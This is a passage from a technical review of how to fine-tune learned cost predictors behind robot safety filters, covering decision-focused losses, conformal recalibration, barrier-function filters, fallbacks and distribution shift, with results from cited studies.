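Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, do without repairs. Their method, Odece, uses two losses. The infeasibility penalty loss applies when the solver's plan breaks a true constraint, and it pushes the predictions towards values that would have ruled that plan out. The optimality-preserving loss pushes them towards values that allow the truly best plan. With g for the predicted weight of a plan minus the capacity, the losses for one constraint are:

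infeasibility penalty loss = ln(1 + e^(m − g)), with g for the solver's plan

optimality-preserving loss = ln(1 + e^(m + g)), with g for the truly best plan

total = α · infeasibility penalty loss + (1 − α) · optimality-preserving loss

Here m is a safety margin, and α sets how much weight avoiding violations gets.

In the example with indivisible items, suppose the predicted weight of B is 1 kg too low, so the solver packs A and B. The first loss raises the predicted weights of A and B. The second lowers those of A and C, because A and C form the best plan. At α = 0.5, the two changes to A's predicted weight cancel, so a small step raises the predicted weight of B and lowers that of C. The solver then correctly packs A and C, but the predicted weight of C, which was exact, is now slightly too low.

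Neither loss needs a derivative of the solver's decision. The solver supplies the plan, and ordinary back-propagation computes the gradient. For an accept-or-reject filter, g becomes c_φ(s,a) − d. The first loss raises the predicted cost of each false acceptance, and the second lowers the predicted cost of safe actions that the filter should accept. Both losses avoid the zero gradient without any of the estimators described earlier.

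Mandi and colleagues tested three problems. Two were knapsacks with 50 items and three capacity limits, in which a linear model predicted either the weights or the capacities. In the third, a neural network predicted the metal content of ores from ten suppliers, and the solver bought the cheapest mixture with enough copper and zinc for a brass alloy. Each cell gives the share of plans that broke a true constraint, then the average regret of the plans that did not:

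| Training | Knapsack weights | Knapsack capacities | Brass alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 33.5%, 0.063 | 58.8%, 0.171 | 53.2%, 0.169 |
| Odece, α = 0.2 | 95.2%, 0.017 | 79.1%, 0.123 | 79.0%, 0.081 |
| Odece, α = 0.5 | 13.4%, 0.081 | 5.3%, 0.392 | 47.1%, 0.270 |
| Odece, α = 0.8 | 6.5%, 0.127 | 3.8%, 0.428 | 17.4%, 0.486 |

These are the ends and the middle of the range they tested. They describe α = 0 and α = 1 as unrealistic because α = 0 can lead to packing every item and α = 1 can lead to packing none.

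At α = 0.2, violations rose well above those of regression in all three problems. Regret was low at this setting partly because it was measured only on plans that satisfied the constraints, which for knapsack weights were about one in twenty. At α = 0.8, violations fell sharply and regret rose, but no setting eliminated violations.

The parameter α also controls the violation rate only roughly. For knapsack weights, the rate was 84.5% at α = 0.3, 57.0% at 0.4 and 13.4% at 0.5. For capacities at α = 0.3, it averaged 57.2% across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 26.9 points. An engineer who needs a particular violation rate would have to measure it after each run.

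A large repair penalty did not solve the problem either. Mandi and colleagues trained an earlier method with a very high penalty for repairs, then tested it without repairs. On knapsack weights, over 99% of its plans were infeasible. On the alloy problem, the infeasible share was close to zero in some runs and about 99% in others. This suggests that a high penalty can make training unstable, though they used their own implementation of a competing method, and other settings might do better.

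Much of Odece's success depends on data that a robot may not have. The training set contains the true weights of all items, including those that the solver leaves out. The infeasibility penalty loss requires only a label for whether the chosen plan broke a constraint, which a robot can often observe for the actions it executes. But the optimality-preserving loss requires the true best plan, which for a filter includes safe actions that it rejected and whose cost nobody observed. If an engineer used only the infeasibility penalty loss because its labels were available, the filter could become steadily stricter, like the solver that packs nothing. A simulator can supply both kinds of label.

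More recent methods also use true constraint values. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) replaces the solver with a neural network and trains the predictor on objective and constraint losses computed from observed parameters. *Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs* (2026) requires the predicted limits to admit the true best solution, and reports that its models usually achieve this. In a filter, this would reduce false rejections but would not rule out false acceptances, because limits that are too loose also admit the best solution.

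Each plan in these experiments is a separate problem, whereas a filter decides many times per episode. If 3.8% of a filter's decisions violated a constraint, as in the best result above, and the violations were independent, about 98% of 100-decision episodes would contain at least one. Each decision also changes the states that follow, an effect these knapsack experiments don't test.

### Limiting how far predictions can move

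Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, leave the original model unchanged and multiply each of its predictions by a learned factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so no amount of training can move a prediction by more than a fraction ε of its original value. They prove that the root-mean-square error grows by at most ε times the root-mean-square of the original predictions.

One test used data from the ride-hailing company DiDi to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities:

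| Predictor | Regret | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (boosted decision trees) | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained on decisions without a limit | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Original model with limited fine-tuning | 2.39% | 0.49 |

The limited version achieved about the same regret as the unlimited one, with far less prediction error. The comparison is inexact because the unlimited version is a different type of model. In a second test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the output of a market simulator. Regret fell from 2.79% to 2.11%, and the error barely changed. Regret stopped improving once ε exceeded about 0.2, while the error kept growing.

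These results concern predictions in the objective. The constraints were known, so the experiments did not measure violations, and Yang and colleagues leave uncertain constraints to future work. The limit also applies to a filter. If the filter accepts fine-tuned predictions of at most d, the original predictions can have been at most d/(1 − ε). With d = 0.10, this is 0.125 for ε = 0.2 and 0.20 for ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, fine-tuning could therefore double the highest original prediction that the filter accepts, and the gradient of task return may lower many borderline predictions at once.

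### Violations without fine-tuning

In these experiments, between a third and nearly all of the plans needed correction when predictors were trained only by regression. This is partly due to the selection effect described earlier, in which the solver tends to select plans whose cost the model underestimates. Some violations would therefore occur even without further training.

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with fixed predictors, on problems such as designing a water network. They added a safety margin that covered the model's error on about 90% of random inputs, but in the worst case it covered the error on only 17% of the decisions the solver returned.

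Their theoretical example shows that a larger margin may not help. Let u and v lie between 0 and 1, and let the true constraint be u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint is v ≤ 1, which leaves out u, so its error equals u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. If the objective improves as u and v increase, the solver then returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which violates the true constraint. A margin of 0.99 still gives a violation, at u = 1 and v = 0.01. If every task has an objective of this kind, every decision violates the true constraint.

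*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) comes closer to an accept-or-reject filter. In its toy problem, a fixed safety model rejects some candidates, and the system picks the accepted candidate with the highest learned reward. A few unsafe candidates pass, and the reward model sometimes greatly overrates them. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 8,192 raised the unsafe share of accepted choices from 2.3% to 99.96% and lowered the average true reward from 0.786 to 0.200. When the system instead chose at random among the accepted candidates, the unsafe share stayed near 2.3%. The effect requires unsafe candidates that pass the filter and have overrated rewards, which the toy problem includes by design.

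A policy that learns behind a filter searches in a similar way, but gradually. So if violations rose after end-to-end fine-tuning, the updates to φ might explain only part of the increase. A fair test would compare these violations with those of the same policy trained for equally long behind a frozen predictor.

### Cost critics under optimisation

Unlike the knapsack studies, constrained reinforcement learning involves long sequences of decisions that affect one another. Gao and colleagues measured the underestimation with both CPO, which limits the size of each policy update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training. They trace it to when the policy exceeds its cost limit and the algorithm moves the policy towards actions with the lowest estimated cost.

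MICE, an algorithm designed to correct this underestimation, stores unsafe states that the policy has visited and adds an extra cost to similar states, which raises the critic's estimates there. Violations during training fell significantly, and returns stayed comparable. This supports the view that underestimation causes violations, but not conclusively, because an extra cost near known unsafe states would make a policy more cautious even if the original estimates were accurate.

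*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same problem for policies trained entirely on recorded data. Like Wu and colleagues, it raises the cost estimate where several critics disagree, and it notes that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

The critics in all these studies except the last keep learning from observed costs while the policy changes. This can correct some underestimates, because the policy visits states that look safer than they are and the critics learn from the true costs observed there. A predictor fine-tuned only on task return would not get this correction.

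Learned costs can also be too high. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns a cost function from safety labels. The learned cost closely matched the true cost when each state had its own label, but it was slightly too high when one label covered a whole trajectory, presumably because harmless steps then shared a label with a dangerous one. A filter trained on trajectory-level labels would start out too strict, so fine-tuning on task return could correct some false rejections before it caused false acceptances.

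## Which safeguards keep a guarantee valid after fine-tuning?

A statistical guarantee no longer applies once fine-tuning changes φ. An engineer can establish a new one by freezing the updated predictor and choosing the threshold again on fresh data, or can restrict what the task loss can change so that the original guarantee still applies. Both approaches need a safe fallback, and either can fail if the policy changes.

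### Recalibration on fresh data

Conformal risk control is a rule for choosing a threshold from labelled cases. The engineer collects N proposals that played no part in training and records whether the true cost of each exceeds the limit. For a threshold d, let Lᵢ(d) be 1 if the filter accepts case i and its true cost exceeds the limit, and 0 otherwise. The rule takes the largest d for which

(1 + L₁(d) + … + L_N(d)) / (N + 1) ≤ α

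α is the target error rate, and the extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next, unseen case. With 999 held-out cases and α = 5%, at most 49 may be false acceptances, because (1 + 49)/1000 = 5%. The engineer sorts the predicted costs of the held-out cases that are too costly, sets d to the 50th lowest, and accepts only predictions strictly below d.

*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) credits the rule to Angelopoulos and colleagues and notes that conformal guarantees assume no particular data distribution and hold for any model. A predictor badly distorted by fine-tuning therefore gets the same bound as an accurate one. The rule requires exchangeability and a loss that never falls as d rises. The loss here meets the second condition because raising d only adds accepted actions.

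The bound limits the probability that a proposal is both accepted and too costly, not the failure rate among accepted actions. A 5% bound allows about 6% of accepted actions to be too costly if the filter accepts 80% of proposals, and 25% if it accepts 20%. The rule cannot target this failure rate directly, because the rate can fall as d rises, for instance when the newly accepted actions are all safe.

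If only 4% of proposals are too costly, a filter that accepts everything already meets a limit of α = 5%, so rare hazards need a much smaller α. The smallest α that N cases can support is 1/(N + 1). With 999 cases, this is 0.1%, and the filter can make no false acceptances among them.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 cases and a 5% limit, the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 99 cases, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points.

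In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrate the filter's threshold only on hazards, meaning actions after which the fallback can no longer prevent a failure. With n held-out hazards and a target δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest hazard score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. This bounds the share of hazards that the filter accepts. The bound still holds if hazards become more common, as long as they look the same.

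Either kind of calibration needs labels for every action the new filter might accept, including some the old filter rejected. A simulator can supply the labels missing from the old filter's logs. Without one, the engineer can use the first rule and count every unlabelled case as too costly, which keeps the bound valid but makes the threshold stricter.

### What recalibration cancels

In the running example, following the reward gradient raised φ until the filter accepted everything. Suppose the engineer then recalibrates the threshold d with α = 0.05 and unlimited data. The predictor outputs u − φ, so the filter accepts true costs up to d + φ. With the limit at 0.5, false acceptances make up a share d + φ − 0.5 of all proposals. Recalibration sets this share to 0.05, so d = 0.55 − φ.

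For any φ up to 0.5, the recalibrated filter accepts true costs up to 0.55 and has an average gain of 0.055. As φ drifts from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.05, which cancels the drop in predictions, so no decision changes. The cancellation is also exact with a finite calibration set, because lowering every prediction by 0.2 lowers the 50th-lowest prediction, and therefore the threshold, by 0.2.

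With recalibration, a change that preserves the order of the predictions cannot raise the return, so fine-tuning can raise it only by changing how the predictor ranks actions.

A better ranking can be worth a lot, as Mootz and colleagues found with a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze containing a block. The ball's camera shows the block, and the filter brakes the ball after a rejection. They built filters on three latents, which are the internal summaries that a network computes from its observations, and calibrated all three to accept 2% of hazards:

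| Source of the latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block, accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model, trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions. The results come from a single maze, and each world model was trained only once.

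The column on block hazards shows that a bound on an average can hold even when the filter often fails on one kind of hazard. The first filter could not detect the block, so it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, but it met the 2% target because it accepted few others. Fine-tuning on reward could likewise concentrate false acceptances in one kind of situation without breaking the bound.

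Fine-tuning could also concentrate false acceptances in the most rewarding actions. Suppose a false acceptance means an accepted action that ends in a collision. The rule then limits the total collision probability of the accepted actions, averaged over all proposals. An action with a collision probability of 0.30 uses as much of this limit as three actions with probabilities of 0.10 each. If the risky action gains 6 and the others gain 1 each, accepting the risky action and rejecting the other three gives the highest return. Training would lower its predicted cost below theirs, and recalibration would not reverse this. An engineer who needs to limit the risk of each action has to enforce that limit separately.

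### Training through the calibration step

If calibration will reset the threshold after training, the predictor's training should account for that reset. *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for making robust decisions from uncertain forecasts. A network defines a set of plausible outcomes, and a solver chooses the decision with the best worst case within that set. Calibration determines the set's size so that it contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

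Their method calibrates inside every training step, an idea they take from earlier work by Stutz and colleagues. Applied to a filter, the steps would be:

1. Split each training batch at random into a calibration half and a prediction half.
2. Compute the threshold d from the calibration half.
3. Run the filter with that threshold on the prediction half and compute the task loss.
4. Back-propagate through the predictions and the threshold, and update φ.
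5. After training, freeze φ and compute the final threshold on fresh data.

The threshold d equals the predicted cost of one calibration case, (s\*, a\*), so ∇d = ∇c_φ(s\*, a\*) unless two cases tie. Stutz and colleagues had used a smoothed approximation, which Yeh and colleagues found unnecessary.

When d moves with φ, the boundary formula for the filter's average outcome becomes:

∇J = −p(d) · E[Δ · (∇c_φ − ∇d) | c_φ = d]

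Only changes relative to the threshold now matter. In the running example, both gradients equal −1, so ∇J = 0 and training no longer drifts. With real data, ∇d comes from a single case in each batch, so it is noisy. The calibration half must also contain at least 1/α − 1 cases (19 for a 5% limit, 99 for a 1% limit).

Yeh and colleagues tested the 2024 method on scheduling a grid battery from predicted electricity prices and on choosing an investment portfolio. In the battery task, for all three shapes of uncertainty set and all four error levels they tried, the method did better than training the forecast and the decision separately. The most flexible shape improved the task loss by up to 42% over the best separately trained box and up to 209% over the best separately trained ellipse, though some of that gain comes from the shape itself. Coverage, the share of true outcomes inside the set,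 stayed close to its target.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended this approach from uncertainty sets to any loss that conformal risk control can handle. One of their tasks closely resembles a filter. A network estimates the probability that each pixel of a colonoscopy image belongs to a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, and the system clears pixels whose probability is below a threshold. Clearing a polyp pixel corresponds to a false acceptance, and flagging a healthy one to a false rejection.

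One experiment compared three versions of a pre-trained network, with the missed share of polyp pixels limited to 1%, 5% or 10%. The first received only a calibrated threshold, the second was trained further on ordinary classification loss before calibration, and the third was trained through calibration. All three kept the missed share at its target. With the 1% limit, the first two flagged up to 80% of healthy pixels. Training through calibration reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average across the limits.

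In their other task, a network predicts electricity prices, a solver plans when to charge and discharge a battery, and calibration scales the plan down until the financial risk is acceptable. Fine-tuning the network on the task loss and then calibrating did not improve average performance over calibration alone. Training through calibration improved it by 7.2% to 22.6% in the nine settings tested. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning improves the plans at full scale, but calibration then shrinks them.

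In the battery task, the limit applied to the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Yeh and colleagues control it by applying the same rule to transformed losses:

t + max(0, L − t)/(1 − δ)

For the worst 10%, δ is 0.9. With t = 1, a loss of 0.5 counts as 1 and a loss of 3 counts as 21. The value of t must come from data outside the calibration set. A filter could use this version when some collisions are much worse than others.

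Training through calibration makes the threshold differentiable, but the accept-or-reject decision in step 3 still needs one of the estimators described earlier. The polyp task uses a sigmoid, which can make the training objective a poor approximation of the real one. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers trained to output small sets of possible labels. When a sigmoid replaced the hard rule, the smoothed set size stayed far from the true set size throughout training. This error can waste training effort, but it does not affect the final guarantee, which comes from calibrating the hard rule.

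Step 5 needs data unused in training because a flexible network can memorise its calibration cases. It could give every dangerous action among the 999 a predicted cost near 1. There would then be almost no false acceptances at d = 0.99, so the rule would set the threshold at least that high, and new dangerous actions with ordinary predictions would pass. Calibrating twenty fine-tuned versions on the same data and keeping the best causes a milder form of the same problem, because the choice of predictor then depends on those data. Mootz and colleagues avoided this by generating their calibration and test episodes only after fixing all models and settings.

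### Confining what the task loss can change

A simple restriction is to freeze the original predictor c₀ and its threshold, and train only a correction that cannot be negative:

c_φ(s,a) = c₀(s,a) + g_φ(s,a), with g_φ ≥ 0

The new filter accepts only actions that the old one would also have accepted. If no action accepted by the old filter has a true cost above 0.10, the same is true of the new filter, however training changes g_φ. For the same states and proposals, the probability of accepting a too-costly action cannot rise, but the share of accepted actions that are too costly can. For example, if 10 of 100 accepted actions are too costly and the correction rejects 80 safe ones, that share rises from 10% to 50%.

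This restriction also rules out the main benefit of fine-tuning, because the correction g_φ cannot undo a false rejection. Where the fallback earns little reward, the task gradient pushes g_φ towards zero, which restores the original filter. For fine-tuning to improve on that filter, the original guarantee has to cover more than one filter setting.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* describes a filter of this type for simulated racing cars. A barrier function h measures the clearance that remains if the car starts one of three braking manoeuvres. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps h at or above (1 − γ) times its current value. For example, a clearance of 1 metre may shrink in one step to 0.92 metres with γ = 0.08, or to 0.45 metres with γ = 0.55. Every γ in the range is safe under the filter's assumptions, so any method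 can be used to choose it. The system bases γ on a confidence score, which is low when the car's sensor readings look unlike the policy's training data.

Each row below covers 60 laps with the grip that the filter assumes and 60 on a more slippery track:

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Fixed, γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
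| Fixed, γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| γ set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

An engineer could use lap time to train the rule that sets γ without losing the guarantee at the expected grip. But no setting causes a crash at that grip, so nothing in the training would favor caution. The rule might settle on the permissive end of the range, which led to crashes on the slippery track. The confidence score could not detect grip, but it helped because it fell at sharp corners, which were unfamiliar to the policy and where low grip mattered most. The experiments are preliminary and were run only in simulation.

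Learned terms can also be added to the filter's optimisation without changing the barrier condition. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) note that the smallest correction now may lead to larger ones later. They therefore train a network W to estimate the total future correction from a given state. The filter minimises the current correction plus a penalty, which applies when the correction and the resulting change in W together exceed a tolerance. The barrier condition remains a strict constraint, so the penalty cannot override it.

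They prove that safety does not depend on the accuracy of W, provided that the system model is correct and every safe state has at least one action that satisfies the barrier condition. In a simulated quadrotor task with two obstacles, the learned term reduced the average total correction over 100 new starting points from 200.5 to 101.3. Every run was safe with or without it. Retraining the network from two other random initialisations gave reductions of 49% and 51%. The tests used the same obstacles as training and a simulator that matched the filter's model, so they did not check the assumptions behind the proof.

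W learns from estimates of future corrections rather than from task return, but the proof holds even when W is badly wrong, so it would also hold if W were trained on task return. The barrier condition is harder to obtain. Autenrieb and colleagues know the obstacle positions and the equations of motion, whereas a cost predictor that works from camera images is often used because no such model is available.

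Without a verified condition, an engineer can still train a ranker on task return and use the frozen cost predictor to check its choices. The ranker chooses among candidate actions, and the check rejects any whose predicted cost is too high. Training the ranker doesn't change which actions pass the check, but the ranker will tend to find unsafe ones that do, as in the earlier toy problem with thousands of candidates. The check must therefore be accurate for all or nearly all actions.

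The check also has to be frozen, including every layer that feeds into it. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) attach a cost predictor to a policy network and fit the predictor only to observed costs. A stop-gradient, which passes values forward but blocks gradients, keeps the cost loss from changing the policy's layers.

In a filter, an engineer could block gradients so that the task loss doesn't update the cost predictor's own parameters. But if the policy and the predictor share layers, the task loss can still change those layers, which alters the predictor's inputs and therefore its outputs. The safe choice is to give the predictor its own frozen copy of those layers or a separate encoder, as in the best design that Mootz and colleagues tested.

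### A fallback that is safe

Rejecting an action reduces risk only if the fallback is safer than the action. Suppose a robot's fallback is to brake, and braking on a busy road fails with probability 0.08. Rejecting an action that fails with probability 0.05 then raises the risk. A stricter threshold, or a correction that can only make the filter more cautious, could therefore make this robot more dangerous.

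Calibration does not protect against failures of the fallback. The usual rule counts only false acceptances, so it assumes that rejections are harmless. If the loss also counted fallback failures, it could rise as the threshold fell, and conformal risk control would no longer apply.

Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the fallback, started from that state, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends where the robot can stay safe forever. An action is acceptable if it leads to a recoverable state. If the robot starts in a recoverable state and the filter rejects the proposed action, the fallback keeps the robot in a recoverable state, so the robot can leave the recoverable set only if the filter wrongly accepts an action.

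In the maze, the fallback was to brake. In all 2,500 simulated checks, the ball had stopped after ten braking actions and touched nothing after that. A walking robot or an aircraft cannot simply stop, so its fallback needs a more demanding test. If fine-tuning changes the fallback, the engineer has to test it again after each update. This applies to a recovery policy that minimises predicted cost, because the policy changes whenever φ does.

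### When the policy changes

All the conformal bounds above assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. In the recalibrated running example, the filter accepts true costs up to 0.55, and false acceptances make up 5% of proposals. Suppose φ and d stay fixed, but the policy learns to propose only actions with true costs between 0.5 and 0.6, because these have the highest reward among actions likely to pass. The filter now accepts half of all proposals, and every accepted action is too costly.

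Calibrating on hazards alone does not help here. The filter accepted 10% of hazards before the change and accepts 50% after it, because the new hazards all lie close to the boundary.

The bound that Mootz and colleagues prove has this limitation because their calibration data came from random actions. They leave the extension to a planner's proposals to future work. When a planner controlled the ball, adding the filter with the separate encoder still reduced the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in contact with the block from 11% to 1%. These results were measured with only one planner, and the theorem does not cover them.

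A guarantee can also fail as time passes, just as it can under a new policy. In a version of the battery task, Yeh and colleagues trained and calibrated the 2024 method on the first 80% of days and tested it on the rest. Coverage fell below the guaranteed level, and it generally fell further for the more flexible uncertainty sets.

Successive steps of an episode also depend on one another, so treating them as exchangeable overstates the evidence. A thousand steps from ten episodes contain much less information than a thousand separate episodes. Mootz and colleagues therefore took only one hazard from each of 598 calibration episodes. Their bound also covers only one decision at a time. Hazards made up about 17% of their logged actions, so accepting 2% of hazards gives a risk of about 0.34% per decision. Over 60 decisions, the risks could add up to about 20%, even if every step resembled the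 calibration data.

An engineer can calibrate on whole episodes instead. The loss is 1 if an episode contains any false acceptance, and with 999 independent episodes and a 5% limit, at most 49 episodes may contain a false acceptance. But changing the threshold changes which states the robot visits later, so the engineer has to run each episode again at every candidate threshold. A stricter threshold may also lead to a false acceptance that a looser one would have avoided. To satisfy the rule's condition, the engineer can assign each threshold the worst result at that threshold or any stricter one. This requires a simulator, and the bound then applies to the simulated robot.

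Whole-episode calibration still covers only the policy that generated the episodes. The engineer therefore has to finish training the policy and the predictor and freeze both before calibrating. Each later update to either requires new calibration data.

Some methods adjust the filter during operation instead. Mootz and colleagues cite work by Huriot and colleagues that uses adaptive conformal inference, which changes the threshold in response to recent errors and bounds the error rate over the long run. Kwon and colleagues similarly adjust a penalty on predicted cost, raising it after an episode that exceeds its cost budget and lowering it after one that stays below. With the adjustment, average cost was lower in all five of their test environments, and average return was lower in four. They state that the method does not guarantee staying within the budget. Such methods correct the filter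 only after the robot has incurred the cost, so they suit small, frequent costs better than collisions.
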